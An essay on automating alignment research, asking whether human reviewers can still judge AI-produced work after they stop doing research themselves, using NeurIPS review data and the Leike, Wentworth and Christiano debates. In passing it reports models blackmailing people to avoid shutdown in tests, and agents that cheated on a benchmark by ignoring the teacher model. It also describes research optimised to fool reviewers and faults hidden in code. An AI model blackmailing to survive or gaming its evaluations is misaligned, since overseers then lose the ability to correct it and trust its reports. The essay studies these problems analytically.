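# Does checking alignment research stay easier than doing it once the reviewers stop doing research?

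## The plan to automate alignment research, and what becomes of its reviewers

Alignment research is work on getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend, and on finding out whether they do. Alignment concerns a system's aims, not its competence or morals. For example, a model that runs a huge phishing attack because a scammer wants one is well aligned with the scammer, as Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, a journalist's introduction to the subject, explains.

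Much alignment research is experimental. Researchers build a test in which a model has some reason to misbehave, count how often it does, change the training and count again. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, describes such a case in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). In tests, several models released in 2025 would blackmail people to prevent their own shutdown. Anthropic's researchers made training data against this kind of behaviour, and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) onwards its rate was close to zero. Other parts of the field depend on argument. A model that passes every test may act differently once it is more capable and works alone, so somebody has to judge how strong the tests are as evidence.

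### From alignment MVP to hand-off

Few people do alignment research. Transformer reports an estimate that about 100 full-time researchers were thinking seriously about catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and about 600 by 2025. Meanwhile, AI has begun to speed up AI development. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith fears that work on AI capabilities will accelerate while safety work is still limited by the speed and small number of human researchers.

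This is why some researchers plan to automate alignment research, with AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) doing much or all of the work while people set the goals and judge the results. Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed in 2022 that people need not solve the whole alignment problem on their own. They could instead build an "alignment MVP", an AI system aligned well enough to speed up the work of aligning more capable ones. The name comes from the "minimum viable product" that software companies release first. Carlsmith uses the term for a more demanding standard, AI labour that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that building this is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. So anyone who could build an aligned superintelligence directly could build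 the MVP first, and the MVP route may be the only one open to people.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the plan as a sequence. Many copies of the current system, Agent N, work with human researchers to find ways to align its successor, Agent N+1. Their work ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely Agent N+1 is to be free of hidden aims of its own. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which joins the workforce that studies Agent N+2. The plan requires a trustworthy Agent 0, and each step in capability must be small enough for the older agent to do the research that the newer one requires.

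Early in the plan, agents write code, build test environments, monitor other models for bad behaviour and optimise whatever metric people give them. People choose the targets, decide whether a result holds outside the experiment that produced it, and assemble the safety assessment. Later, the agents invent the research directions and the measures of success, and draft more and more of the assessments. Bowkis and colleagues compare the remaining human role to that of a funding body that evaluates the results of its grants.

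The last stage would be what Carlsmith calls hand-off, when people no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring that the research is safe or good. An alignment MVP does not imply hand-off, because people could still supervise agents that do better research than they do, for instance by reading the work as it appears and stepping in only when they find a problem. Reviewers matter between these two stages, when people no longer produce most of the research but are still responsible for its quality.

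That stretch could be long, and supporters of the plan have a reason to think people can cope with it. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike proposed automating the generation of most alignment work and having people concentrate on evaluating it, which he considered much easier. The claim that judging a piece of work takes less effort or skill than producing it is called the evaluation-generation asymmetry. In 2026 he added that people will be able to follow what a human-level automated researcher does, since "it's our domain of expertise after all". Today's researchers acquired that expertise by doing the research.

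### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Agents will take over some research tasks before others. Bowkis and colleagues place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, a distinction they borrow from Leike. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success on which experts reliably agree. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer. Deciding whether a photograph shows a bus is also fuzzy, strictly speaking, but people get it right without being able to state a rule. The troublesome fuzzy tasks are those on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

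Alignment research is often harder to check than research on making models more capable. A researcher who wants a more capable model can train one, run a benchmark, adjust and repeat. Nobody can safely release a possibly dangerous model to see whether it does harm, so alignment researchers rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then have to judge what that evidence shows.

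Crisp tasks also involve fuzzy decisions. An agent that probes a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation, how to read the transcript and what to put in the summary. A reviewer who sees only the final score may not know these choices exist unless they have made them by hand before.

### How far the laboratories had moved by late 2026

Most of the figures on this come from the companies themselves, and outsiders have checked few of them.

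Leike reported in January 2026 that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing almost all of the company's research code, whereas researchers had written most of it by hand a year earlier. Claude also did most of the reading of transcripts, which are records of what a model did in a test. In an informal poll, alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25% of their headcount to keep these tools. Later that year Anthropic said Claude wrote 80% of its code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that human code review had by then become the bottleneck.

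OpenAI's figures are similar. In September 2026 it reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Fortune (2026) reports that experiments per researcher had reached their highest level since the company began counting in January 2025, and that several teams had dropped their office hours for helping researchers with technical problems because agents now handle much of that work. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an AI "research intern", a system that completes well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

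These numbers measure activity. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) notes that the figure of 3.1 shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers those agents could replace. Staff estimates of their own speed-up are even weaker evidence. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), its review of an Anthropic risk report, the evaluation organisation METR pointed to its earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

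Two experiments at Anthropic come closer to the plan itself. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on a problem in which a strong model learns from a weaker "teacher" model, as people may one day have to teach systems that outperform them. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reaches the best performance it is capable of. Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. They sometimes cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, and told the strong model to pick that answer and ignore the teacher. The researchers caught this and disqualified the entry. When Anthropic tried the agents' best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its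 production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement.

The company had picked the problem because it was well defined and had a single objective score, and it conceded that most alignment problems are not like that. It also concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from having ideas to evaluating them.

The other experiment, from August 2026, tried out a step in the chain from Agent N to Agent N+1. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of its alignment training, and told Sonnet 5 to fix the model's faults. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 fixes within 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the alignment tests, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledges that the tests are only proxies for misbehaviour in real use, and it did not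 check whether the gains survive extensive further training.

OpenAI says that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. These tasks are already close to a reviewer's job.

### Three kinds of reviewer

A practising reviewer still designs, runs and debugs research of the kind under review, a lapsed reviewer used to, and a never-practised reviewer never has. Today's alignment researchers began as practising reviewers of one another's work. If agents take over the experiments, some of these researchers will lapse, and later recruits may never practise.

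Someone may practise one kind of research and have lapsed in another, and a researcher who still designs experiments but has not debugged one for a year falls somewhere between practising and lapsed. Researchers will also lapse at different rates, since Fortune reports that a few users manage many agents while most use them sparingly and hesitantly. The share of code that Claude writes and the number of agent-workdays per human workday don't measure how many researchers still work through a failed experiment themselves.

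In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that people who do less hands-on work could lose the detailed understanding of systems and code that they need to spot errors. They also list reasons review could improve. Agents free up hours that people could spend on review, they leave logs far more complete than any human colleague's notes, and AI tools can help with the checking. Chan and colleagues present all of these effects as possibilities. Because the data to settle the question do not exist yet, they propose measurements, such as how researchers divide their time.

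### What "easier" can mean

The claim that judging research is easier than producing it can be read in at least three ways, and evidence for one reading often doesn't support the others.

- Comparative ease: this person finds judging easier than producing.
- Reach: a person can judge what an AI can produce.
- Reliability: a person's judgement is reliable enough to act on.

Comparative ease requires only that checking research take a person less effort than doing it, so it is easy to satisfy. Carlsmith doubts that an average crowd worker could evaluate new string theory research, even with AI help. That worker could still write a verdict on a string theory paper faster than they could write the paper, but the verdict would be worth little because they couldn't evaluate the work.

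Reviewers' reach depends on what the agents produce as well as on who the reviewers are. Bowkis and colleagues expect it to shrink, because training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves those they overlook. Agents also make mistakes that no human colleague would make, and may come to use arguments that people cannot follow. Bowkis and colleagues set aside agents that deliberately sabotage the research, since honest errors that reviewers miss could be enough to make the plan fail.

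How reliable a verdict must be depends on the decision it informs. A wrong verdict on which experiment to run next wastes some computing time, and the experiment may expose the mistake, but wrongly judging the next model safe could put a dangerous system into use before anyone learns of the error.

An invented example shows how reviewing can become easier relative to doing research while also becoming less reliable. A reviewer who does research takes 200 hours to write a paper and 10 to review one. After some years without doing research, she would need 1,000 hours to write a paper and 20 to review one. Her detection rate, the share of real flaws she finds, has dropped from 70% to 40%. Suppose that 30 of every 100 papers she receives have one serious flaw each, that she rejects a flawed paper only if she finds the flaw, and that she wrongly rejects 10% of sound papers at both times.

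| Invented figures, per 100 papers | While practising | After lapsing |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to produce a paper | 200 | 1,000 |
| Hours to review a paper | 10 | 20 |
| Production hours per review hour | 200 ÷ 10 = 20 | 1,000 ÷ 20 = 50 |
| Flawed papers she approves | 30 × 0.30 = 9 | 30 × 0.60 = 18 |
| Sound papers she approves | 70 × 0.90 = 63 | 70 × 0.90 = 63 |
| Flawed share of approved papers | 9 ÷ 72 = 12.5% | 18 ÷ 81 ≈ 22% |

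Measured in hours, reviewing is now easier relative to research than it was before. Writing a paper takes the reviewer 50 times as long as reviewing one, up from 20 times. The ratio rose because her skills decayed unevenly, so that writing a paper takes her five times as long as it used to and reviewing one takes only twice as long. But more than a fifth of what she approves is wrong, and a thousand hours of reviewing now covers 50 papers instead of 100.

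In general, if a share *f* of papers is flawed, the reviewer finds the flaw with probability *d*, and she wrongly rejects a share *r* of the sound ones, then the flawed share of what she approves is

*f*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*f*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *f*)(1 − *r*)].

The calculation of the flawed share doesn't include the hours. If her detection rate had held at 70%, the flawed share would have stayed at 12.5% even as the ratio climbed to 50. To bring the flawed share down to 5% with the same supply of papers, she would have to find about 89% of the flaws, more than the 70% she found while she was still doing research. The fall from 70% to 40% is an assumption of the example. Counting hours can't show whether reviewers who stop doing research decline by anything like that much, so their detection rates would have to be measured.

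## The case that judging research is easier than producing it

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022), Leike argues by example that evaluating work is easier than producing it, which he calls a very general principle. If this holds for alignment research, his plan can work even with AI systems that are somewhat worse at research than people are.

### Leike's examples

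He begins with formal problems in computer science. Finding the true and false values that satisfy a long logical formula may mean trying an enormous number of combinations, while checking one combination takes a single pass through the formula. Computer scientists call the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly NP, and the class it can solve quickly P. Most believe that some problems in NP are not in P, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, the gap between solving and checking is a mathematical fact about a large class of problems.

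Leike's next example is sport. A game is worth watching only if the audience can tell who won, who is ahead and who is playing well, so most spectators must be able to judge it. Playing also has to be hard enough for the best players to stand out, or the competition would be dull. Football fans can look at the scoreboard, and StarCraft viewers can compare the players' units and economies. Leike concedes that judging a chess position well can be difficult.

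Similarly, comparing two smartphones is far easier than building a better one, even when the comparison is about something vague, such as how nice they are to hold. When buyers can't judge quality, bad products become common. Nutritional supplements often lack the benefits or even the ingredients listed on the label, and finding that out takes expensive laboratory equipment.

Leike also uses employment as evidence. An employer can't spend as much effort assessing an employee's work as the employee spends doing it. If such limited assessment were uninformative, promotions and firings would be close to random, and companies that skipped assessment should outperform those that do it. He doesn't claim that companies get a perfect signal.

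Leike's last example, academic research, is the one nearest to alignment research. He admits that it is notoriously hard to evaluate, that non-experts often make funding decisions, and that researchers chase citation counts and numbers of papers. But he thinks people overlook how much signal peer review contains. He cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in which two committees judged the same papers and made the same accept-or-reject decision 77% of the time. He estimates that writing such a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, with four reviewers spending three hours each.

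### Exceptions and caveats

Leike acknowledges that the principle fails for some tasks. Writing your own signature is easier than deciding whether a squiggle is your signature. Such exceptions make cryptography possible. For example, it is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog but very hard to tell whether a block of scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog.

He also says that his examples don't prove the principle for alignment research, though he thinks they point strongly towards it. (The alignment researcher John Wentworth denies that the principle holds even in general.) One of his caveats is that work designed to mislead the evaluator may be much harder to judge than ordinary work. For instance, someone can plant a hidden fault in a model by controlling only the randomness in its training, and an evaluator who doesn't know this will miss the fault however carefully they read the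 training code. Reviewers can also miss an ordinary mistake if they have never heard of that kind of mistake.

Leike also worries about evaluation without feedback from the real world. Reviewers can normally run a program to see what it does. If the program may contain something harmful, they have to read it carefully before running it, and it might then be easier to rewrite it from scratch than to find a hidden flaw. He cites Rice's theorem, which rules out any general procedure for deciding how programs will behave. Reviewers who have lost the skill to write the program can't fall back on rewriting it.

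His remaining argument is that without the asymmetry, purely human alignment research would be in trouble too. A person who found a solution couldn't convince anyone else that it worked, so every AI developer would have to find it independently. That would be bad, but this doesn't show that the asymmetry holds. Leike describes a similar situation in the same essay when he writes that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any piece of conceptual work is real progress. We can also infer little from the argument about reviewers who have stopped doing research, because the people who had to be convinced in 2022 were mostly researchers with projects of their own.

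### What Leike has said since

In a talk two months later, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), Leike separated finding a flaw from confirming one. People are not good at finding all the bugs in a program, but they can quickly check a reported bug if someone names the line and the input that makes it fail. He hoped that AI critics would find the flaws, so that people could supervise work whose flaws they can recognise once pointed out. He said the hard part is knowing whether a given piece of alignment research is that kind of work. He also expected evaluation to get worse as tasks get harder, and gave economic policy as an example where people may have no good way to tell what works.

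He was even more cautious in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). He said alignment research is easier to evaluate than to do, but that "doesn't mean it's easy to evaluate". In his team's preliminary experiments, people who couldn't code used AI assistance to look for problems in code, and "they didn't even know how to ask the right questions". He added that experts are sometimes wrong and that alignment researchers disagree about many things, so their verdicts can't simply be taken as correct.

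By January 2026, Leike was calling automated alignment research a "hard fuzzy task" in *Alignment is not solved*. He reported that his team had worked on such tasks for much of 2025 with little progress, and didn't know why. He suggested workarounds such as turning parts of the field into measurable problems, or having AI systems try many ideas, filter the findings and repeatedly replicate the most interesting ones. He also noted that decisions that depend on taste take up only a small fraction of researchers' time.

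In a post on X about Anthropic's experiment with nine copies of Claude, Leike wrote that most alignment research "is not very crisp and requires research taste when evaluating". His 2022 essay compared the time it takes to judge research with the time it takes to produce it. The post adds that judging requires taste, and a reviewer who has stopped doing research may have less of it.

### Which tasks are easy to verify

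In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei compares how hard tasks are to do with how hard they are to check. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to check. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but any layperson can see whether the site works. Other tasks take about as long to check as to do. Understanding somebody else's data-processing program and confirming that it works can take as long as writing your own. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it, and a new diet can be proposed in one sentence but take years to test.

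People can make checking easier by preparing for it in advance. Anyone with the answer key can mark a competition mathematics problem, and a good set of test cases lets a programmer check code without reading it line by line. This shifts the need for expertise from the person who checks each solution to the person who writes the key or the tests. A reviewer who has never done research can run a well-made test, but whoever wrote it had to know which failures to test for.

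Wei's "verifier's law" is the claim that the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking one solution takes seconds;
- many checks can run at the same time;
- the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution;
- the check can rank solutions, and not only pass or fail them.

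His evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence, because benchmarks would then include few hard-to-verify tasks that AI could have failed. A better illustration is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes and tests huge numbers of solutions to a single problem, such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons.

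If Wei is right, AI will improve fastest at the research tasks that need the least human judgement to score, and reviewers will be left with the rest. Even a good score needs checking, since people had to catch the agent that cheated in Anthropic's experiment.

### The duplicated review at NeurIPS

Leike's NeurIPS figures are his best evidence, because his other examples aren't about research and don't include measurements. NeurIPS has run the experiment twice.

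Cortes and Lawrence (2021) describe the 2014 experiment, which they ran as the conference's programme chairs, in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. They picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions and split the reviewers at random into two groups. Each of the 170 papers went through the whole process twice, with a different committee each time. Each committee had at least three reviewers and an area chair (a senior researcher who oversees the decision). Authors replied separately to each set of reviews. Area chairs knew which papers were duplicates, but reviewers didn't. Of the 166 papers that finished the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they split on 43.

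The 2021 programme chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues (2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*) report that the two committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23%. Leike's 77% is the corresponding rate of agreement. One committee accepted 206 papers, the other accepted 195, and both accepted 99 of the same papers.

Two committees that picked papers blindly would also agree quite often, because both reject most submissions. If one committee accepts a share *a* of the papers and the other a share *b*, and neither's choices have anything to do with the other's, they agree with probability

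*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

In 2021 one committee accepted 206 of the 882 papers (23.4%) and the other accepted 195 (22.1%). If they had chosen independently at random at those rates, they would have both accepted a paper 5.2% of the time and both rejected it 59.7% of the time, for 65% agreement. The real committees' agreement was 12 percentage points higher, about a third of the 35-point gap between chance and perfect agreement.

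The 2021 total also counts 118 withdrawn papers as agreements, although their authors ended the process. Without them, the committees agreed on 561 of 764 papers, or 73%.

| | 2014 | 2021, all papers | 2021, without withdrawn papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 166 | 882 | 764 |
| Accepted by each committee | 43 and 44 | 206 and 195 | 206 and 195 |
| Same decision | 123 (74%) | 679 (77%) | 561 (73%) |
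| Agreement expected by chance | 61% | 65% | 61% |
| Points above chance | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Share of the distance from chance to full agreement | 33% | 34% | 31% |

Cortes and Lawrence put chance agreement for 2014 a little higher, at about 64%, because they use the acceptance rate of the whole conference, which was slightly lower than that of the committees in the experiment.

Leike also reports that committees agreed 94% of the time on which papers to rate for an oral or spotlight presentation, the conference's highest honours. This figure means very little because the ratings are so rare. Each committee gave them to about 3.1% of papers, and two committees assigning them at random at that rate would agree on 0.969² + 0.031² = 94% of papers. The committees gave such a rating 54 times between them, and the other committee accepted the paper in only 28 of those cases.

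Leike's comparison with the people OpenAI paid to rate AI outputs also fails. He calls 77% much higher than their agreement rate of 70 to 80%, but it lies inside that range. If the raters were choosing the better of two answers, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, so 70 to 80% would be further above chance than any agreement rate the NeurIPS committees reached.

Still, reviewers agree more often than chance would predict. A paper that one committee accepted in 2021 had a 49% chance of acceptance by the other, about twice what blind selection would give. Leike asked whether it should count against his view if reviewers did not agree above chance level, but they do. His claim holds in a weaker form. About 12 hours of reviewing produces a verdict clearly better than guessing, but a rerun of the conference would replace about half the accepted papers.

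Disagreement rates seem to be similar at later conferences. In a preprint, *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used public review scores from ICLR, another large machine learning conference, to simulate second committees for 2017 to 2025. The simulated committees disagreed on 20 to 25% of papers, with no robust trend over time. When Huang tested the method against the 2021 experiment, it predicted 21.9% disagreement among papers that received a decision, but the real figure was 26.6%, so the method probably underestimates disagreement a little.

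### Agreement and correctness

Two committees can agree and both be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence imagine committees that accept papers according to how many references they contain, which would make the committees' decisions consistent but worthless.

Disagreement is more informative, because when a paper has a right decision, two committees that disagree can't both have made it. If every paper in 2021 had a right decision, the 203 disagreements mean that at least 203 of the 1,764 decisions, or 11.5%, were wrong. Both committees may also have made the same mistake on some of the other 679 papers, which the experiment can't detect. Beygelzimer and colleagues describe cases in which one committee found a flaw that the other had missed, so committees sometimes missed flaws that reviewers at the time knew how to find.

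Cortes and Lawrence used citations as an outside standard, though they acknowledge it is flawed. Seven years after the conference, the scores that reviewers had given the 414 accepted papers had no significant correlation with the papers' citation counts (0.05, standard error 0.05). Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which makes a correlation harder to find. Among 680 rejected papers they traced, the correlation was weak, at 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They conclude that reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than strong ones.

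That could suit a plan in which reviewers mainly have to reject bad research. But a low score at NeurIPS doesn't necessarily mean that a reviewer found an error. Reviewers also judged clarity, originality and significance, and Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half the variation in scores was opinion that other reviewers of the same paper didn't share. The 2014 instructions allowed reviewers to call themselves "fairly confident" in a verdict without having checked the mathematics carefully. A reviewer can read a paper closely in three hours but can seldom rerun its experiments in that time.

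Agreement between reviewers could rise even as their detection rate falls, because two committees that both miss every flaw in a batch of polished papers will agree on all of them. If agents learn to avoid the mistakes that people notice, as Bowkis and colleagues expect, committees will have less to disagree about.

### What the examples imply for a reviewer without practice

Checking solutions to the formal problems takes no research practice, because a computer can do it. Someone still has to decide whether the formula captures the question people care about, and P versus NP has no bearing on who is good at that.

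Spectators can judge a game without playing it. Some who have never played may acquire what the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call interactional expertise, mastery of a field's language and judgements without the ability to do its work. But in most of the judging Leike describes, spectators can see the score, and the rules of the game guarantee that the score is right. A reviewer of alignment research often has no such score, like someone watching chess without knowing how the game will end.

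People can judge a smartphone without having built one, because they learn what they need by using it. Safety research is more like supplements, because a bad method may look fine for years. Taking a supplement doesn't help buyers judge it, and only people who have a laboratory and know how to use it can usefully check it.

Jobs are the example closest to the situation of a lapsed reviewer, because many managers used to do the work they now assess. Leike takes the survival of companies that assess their staff as evidence that managers can judge work. He gives no data on how well they judge, or on whether managers who stopped doing the job long ago judge worse than those who did it recently. Companies also learn about their staff from missed deadlines and lost customers, which help correct a manager whose judgment has worsened.

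Conference reviewers are mostly active researchers. Neither NeurIPS experiment compared them with reviewers who had stopped doing research, so we can't tell from the 77% figure whether lapsed reviewers would do as well. The 12-hour figure also assumes practising reviewers. In 2014 most reviewers received four papers, which at Leike's three hours each is about 12 hours of reviewing. His comparison of that time with a working year of research leaves out the research that made it possible to judge a paper in three hours. That omission is fair now, because the reviewers would have done the research anyway. If agents do it instead, the hours reviewers spend staying in practice become part of the time reviewing takes.

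## The case that checking alignment research was never the easier part

Leike's principle could fail even for reviewers who still do research. John Wentworth thinks people believe evaluation is easier than generation because of the examples they have in mind. One example is P versus NP, but NP contains only problems whose solutions are quick to check. In a comment under his essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth writes that P versus NP therefore supports no more than the claim that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation".

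He thinks most practical problems fall outside NP. Before a computer could check that a fridge is the best one for him, he would have to write a formula that is true only of the fridge that best serves his long-term values, and he has no idea how. Another commenter objected that choosing a fridge is neither inside nor outside NP, because complexity theory classifies only formally stated problems. The objection is fair, but it also applies to Leike's example. Nobody has formally stated the problem of judging whether a safety experiment supports its conclusion, so we can't use P versus NP to determine whether judging the experiment is easier than designing it.

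### A program that halts

Wentworth also has a counterexample from computer science. Any programmer can write a program that halts, or eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends. Checking whether someone else's program halts can be far harder. A reviewer can run it, and if it stops she has her answer, but a program that is still running after a year may stop the next day or never. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can settle the question for every program. Writing is easier because the programmer can choose a program he understands, while the reviewer has to check whatever program she is given.

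Paul Christiano, founder of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, replied that a reviewer doesn't have to judge every program. If she asks for a program that halts and can't tell whether the one she gets does, she can send it back and ask for a clearer one. He compares this to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile that is a ten-millionth of an inch over six inches would take a very precise instrument, but the buyer can ask for a taller pile.

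Wentworth answered that borderline cases aren't the real difficulty. A program is secure only if it withstands every input anyone might try, and an author under pressure to pass the check may end up with work that fools both the reviewer and her test. Christiano's rule lets her send back work that puzzles her, but it doesn't protect her when she wrongly believes she has understood the work.

### "Easier" and "easy"

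In the comments on Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), Christiano agreed that recognising good work takes effort, but argued that it takes less than producing it. Elsewhere he wrote that a mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea in the field without being able to come up with one. He added that judging a machine learning paper often requires more than the paper, such as its code or an independent replication.

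Wentworth replied that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If missing one carried a death sentence, he expects that almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano responded that nobody would feel competent to write a paper either if errors carried the same penalty. Christiano is right that a higher standard makes both jobs harder, so it doesn't reverse the comparison. But anyone deciding whether to deploy a model needs reliable reviews, and reviewing can be easier than writing the research without being reliable.

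Christiano and Wentworth also disagreed about software security. It is very hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, but Christiano argued, as Leike does about bugs, that it is much easier to confirm a hole once someone has pointed it out, and that AI systems can do the pointing. He asked for an example of a hole that is hard to confirm. He had looked at results from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks once shown where to look. Wentworth answered that people would mostly fail to notice holes that are hard to confirm, so having seen none is weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano replied that one could look for holes that take 10 or 100 hours to confirm, and that an attacker can always confirm a hole by breaking in.

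In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Mathematicians accepted it until 1890, when Percy Heawood found a gap. They could see the gap once he described it, as Christiano would expect, but expert readers had missed it for eleven years. Someone who approves an alignment result is claiming that no such gap remains. A reviewer who relies on confirming flaws that AI critics report can support this claim only if the critics find all the serious ones.

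### What the buyer doesn't know to ask

Wentworth thinks the hard part of judging expert work is knowing what to pay attention to, which itself takes expertise. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* traces most of his disagreement with Christiano about AI to this. He says that if he researched a random object in his house in depth, he would usually find that it was bad in ways he had never noticed but would have paid to avoid. For instance, a badly placed desk and screen make people hold their necks at a slight angle. The pain comes much later and takes some work to trace to the furniture. Because buyers don't notice such faults, manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

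He sees the same problem when he pays a contractor to write part of an app. He wants to know that the code does what he intends and has no security holes. Formal verification tools, which prove mathematically that a program meets a specification, are meant to guarantee both. But writing the specification takes at least as much work as writing the code, and a security expert would distrust the tool's assumptions. Similarly, given one medical paper about inflammation after skull surgery, he can look for made-up data and statistical tricks, but the paper doesn't contain enough information to tell whether its result is basically right.

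The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that hidden faults in a fridge don't matter to the argument unless building a better fridge would be easier than noticing them. This is a good objection to the household examples. They show that buyers judge badly, but buyers could be even worse at making fridges.

Mark Xu, of the Alignment Research Center, accused Wentworth of jumping from "some properties are hard to verify" to "all the important ones are". Wentworth answered that if people can't verify even one property that an AI system must have for them to survive it, they can't safely outsource aligning that system, however many other properties they can check. One of his candidates is whether a system's notion of "human" or "dead" extends to new situations as ours does. Xu replied that developers can still verify some of the properties that matter, learn how often their training process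 produces the faults they can detect, and change the process. That would lower the risk, but they would be guessing at the faults they can't detect from the ones they can.

Christiano did not reply to the 2024 essay. One commenter noted that he had withdrawn from public discussion of AI safety after joining the US government, so his published arguments may not reflect his current views.

An earlier essay by Wentworth, *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), explains why a buyer's ignorance is hard to fix. It opens with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another and some in green ink, and the expert can't get the client to see that the request makes no sense. Wentworth argues that people who ask AI systems to solve alignment would be in the client's position. Making the AI a better expert wouldn't help much,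 because the client still wouldn't know what to ask for.

In Wentworth's example, somebody asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. The model produces whatever text usually follows such a question on the internet. A colleague inspects the model's internals and reports, correctly, that it is only predicting text. Their boss concludes that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, so they can trust the answer. None of them notices that the answer has nothing to do with whether the plan is good. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler.

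Since these people don't know that anything has gone wrong, they can't improve by trial and error. Wentworth thinks better user interfaces could prevent some mistakes. In a story he tells, possibly about the B-52, pilots kept retracting the landing gear by accident because its lever looked like the one for the flaps, until designers put a small rubber wheel on it. But designers need to know which mistakes to prevent, so they need the expertise that the client lacks. He recommends that the client become an expert, and he thinks even partial expertise makes errors somewhat more likely to be noticed. He advises people who hope to outsource alignment to work on its difficult parts themselves first. If agents take over that work, future reviewers will have fewer chances to follow this advice.

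A later reviewer of the essay objected that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, and that developers could train an AI to explain its work as usefully as possible. But the reviewer acknowledged that people who can't judge alignment research can't test whether explanations that work in other fields still work in this one.

### Work selected for approval

Training agents to produce research that reviewers approve of rewards sound work, but also work that merely looks sound. Wentworth raised this objection in a comment on *A minimal viable product for alignment*. He sees it as an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. This can happen without the agents intending to fool anyone, because training reinforces whatever won approval.

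Another commenter illustrated the problem with made-up numbers. Suppose 2²⁰⁰ possible documents would look to a reviewer like promising alignment proposals, and 2¹⁰⁰ of those are correct. A promising document picked at random would be correct with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero. Reviewers who took longer would find fewer documents convincing. The commenter guessed that 2³⁰⁰ might pass a quick check during training, and 2¹⁵⁰ might still convince Christiano after five years of study. Even then, only one convincing document in 2⁵⁰, about a thousand trillion, would be correct.

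Christiano answered that the same counting argument would apply to people, implying that almost everything a human researcher writes to look like good alignment work is persuasive but bad. He thought this was only partly true. Neither human authors nor AI systems pick documents at random. In his view, fooling the reviewer is obviously easier than doing good work when reviews are short, but doing good work soon becomes easier when reviews are long and well-informed critics point out the flaws.

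Wentworth replied that a person who writes a proposal knows how they arrived at it, and can trust the process as well as the result. He expects AI systems to think so differently from people that faking a line of reasoning people can follow would be easier for them than actually reasoning that way.

The exchange ended on a crux they both recognised. Christiano holds that how well people can evaluate alignment research determines whether they should delegate it. Wentworth holds that better evaluators don't solve the problem until they are close to perfect. If Christiano is right, a decline in reviewers' skill could do serious damage. On Wentworth's view it would do less, because practising reviewers are already not good enough. But this is in tension with the advice in his 2023 essay that even partial expertise is worth having.

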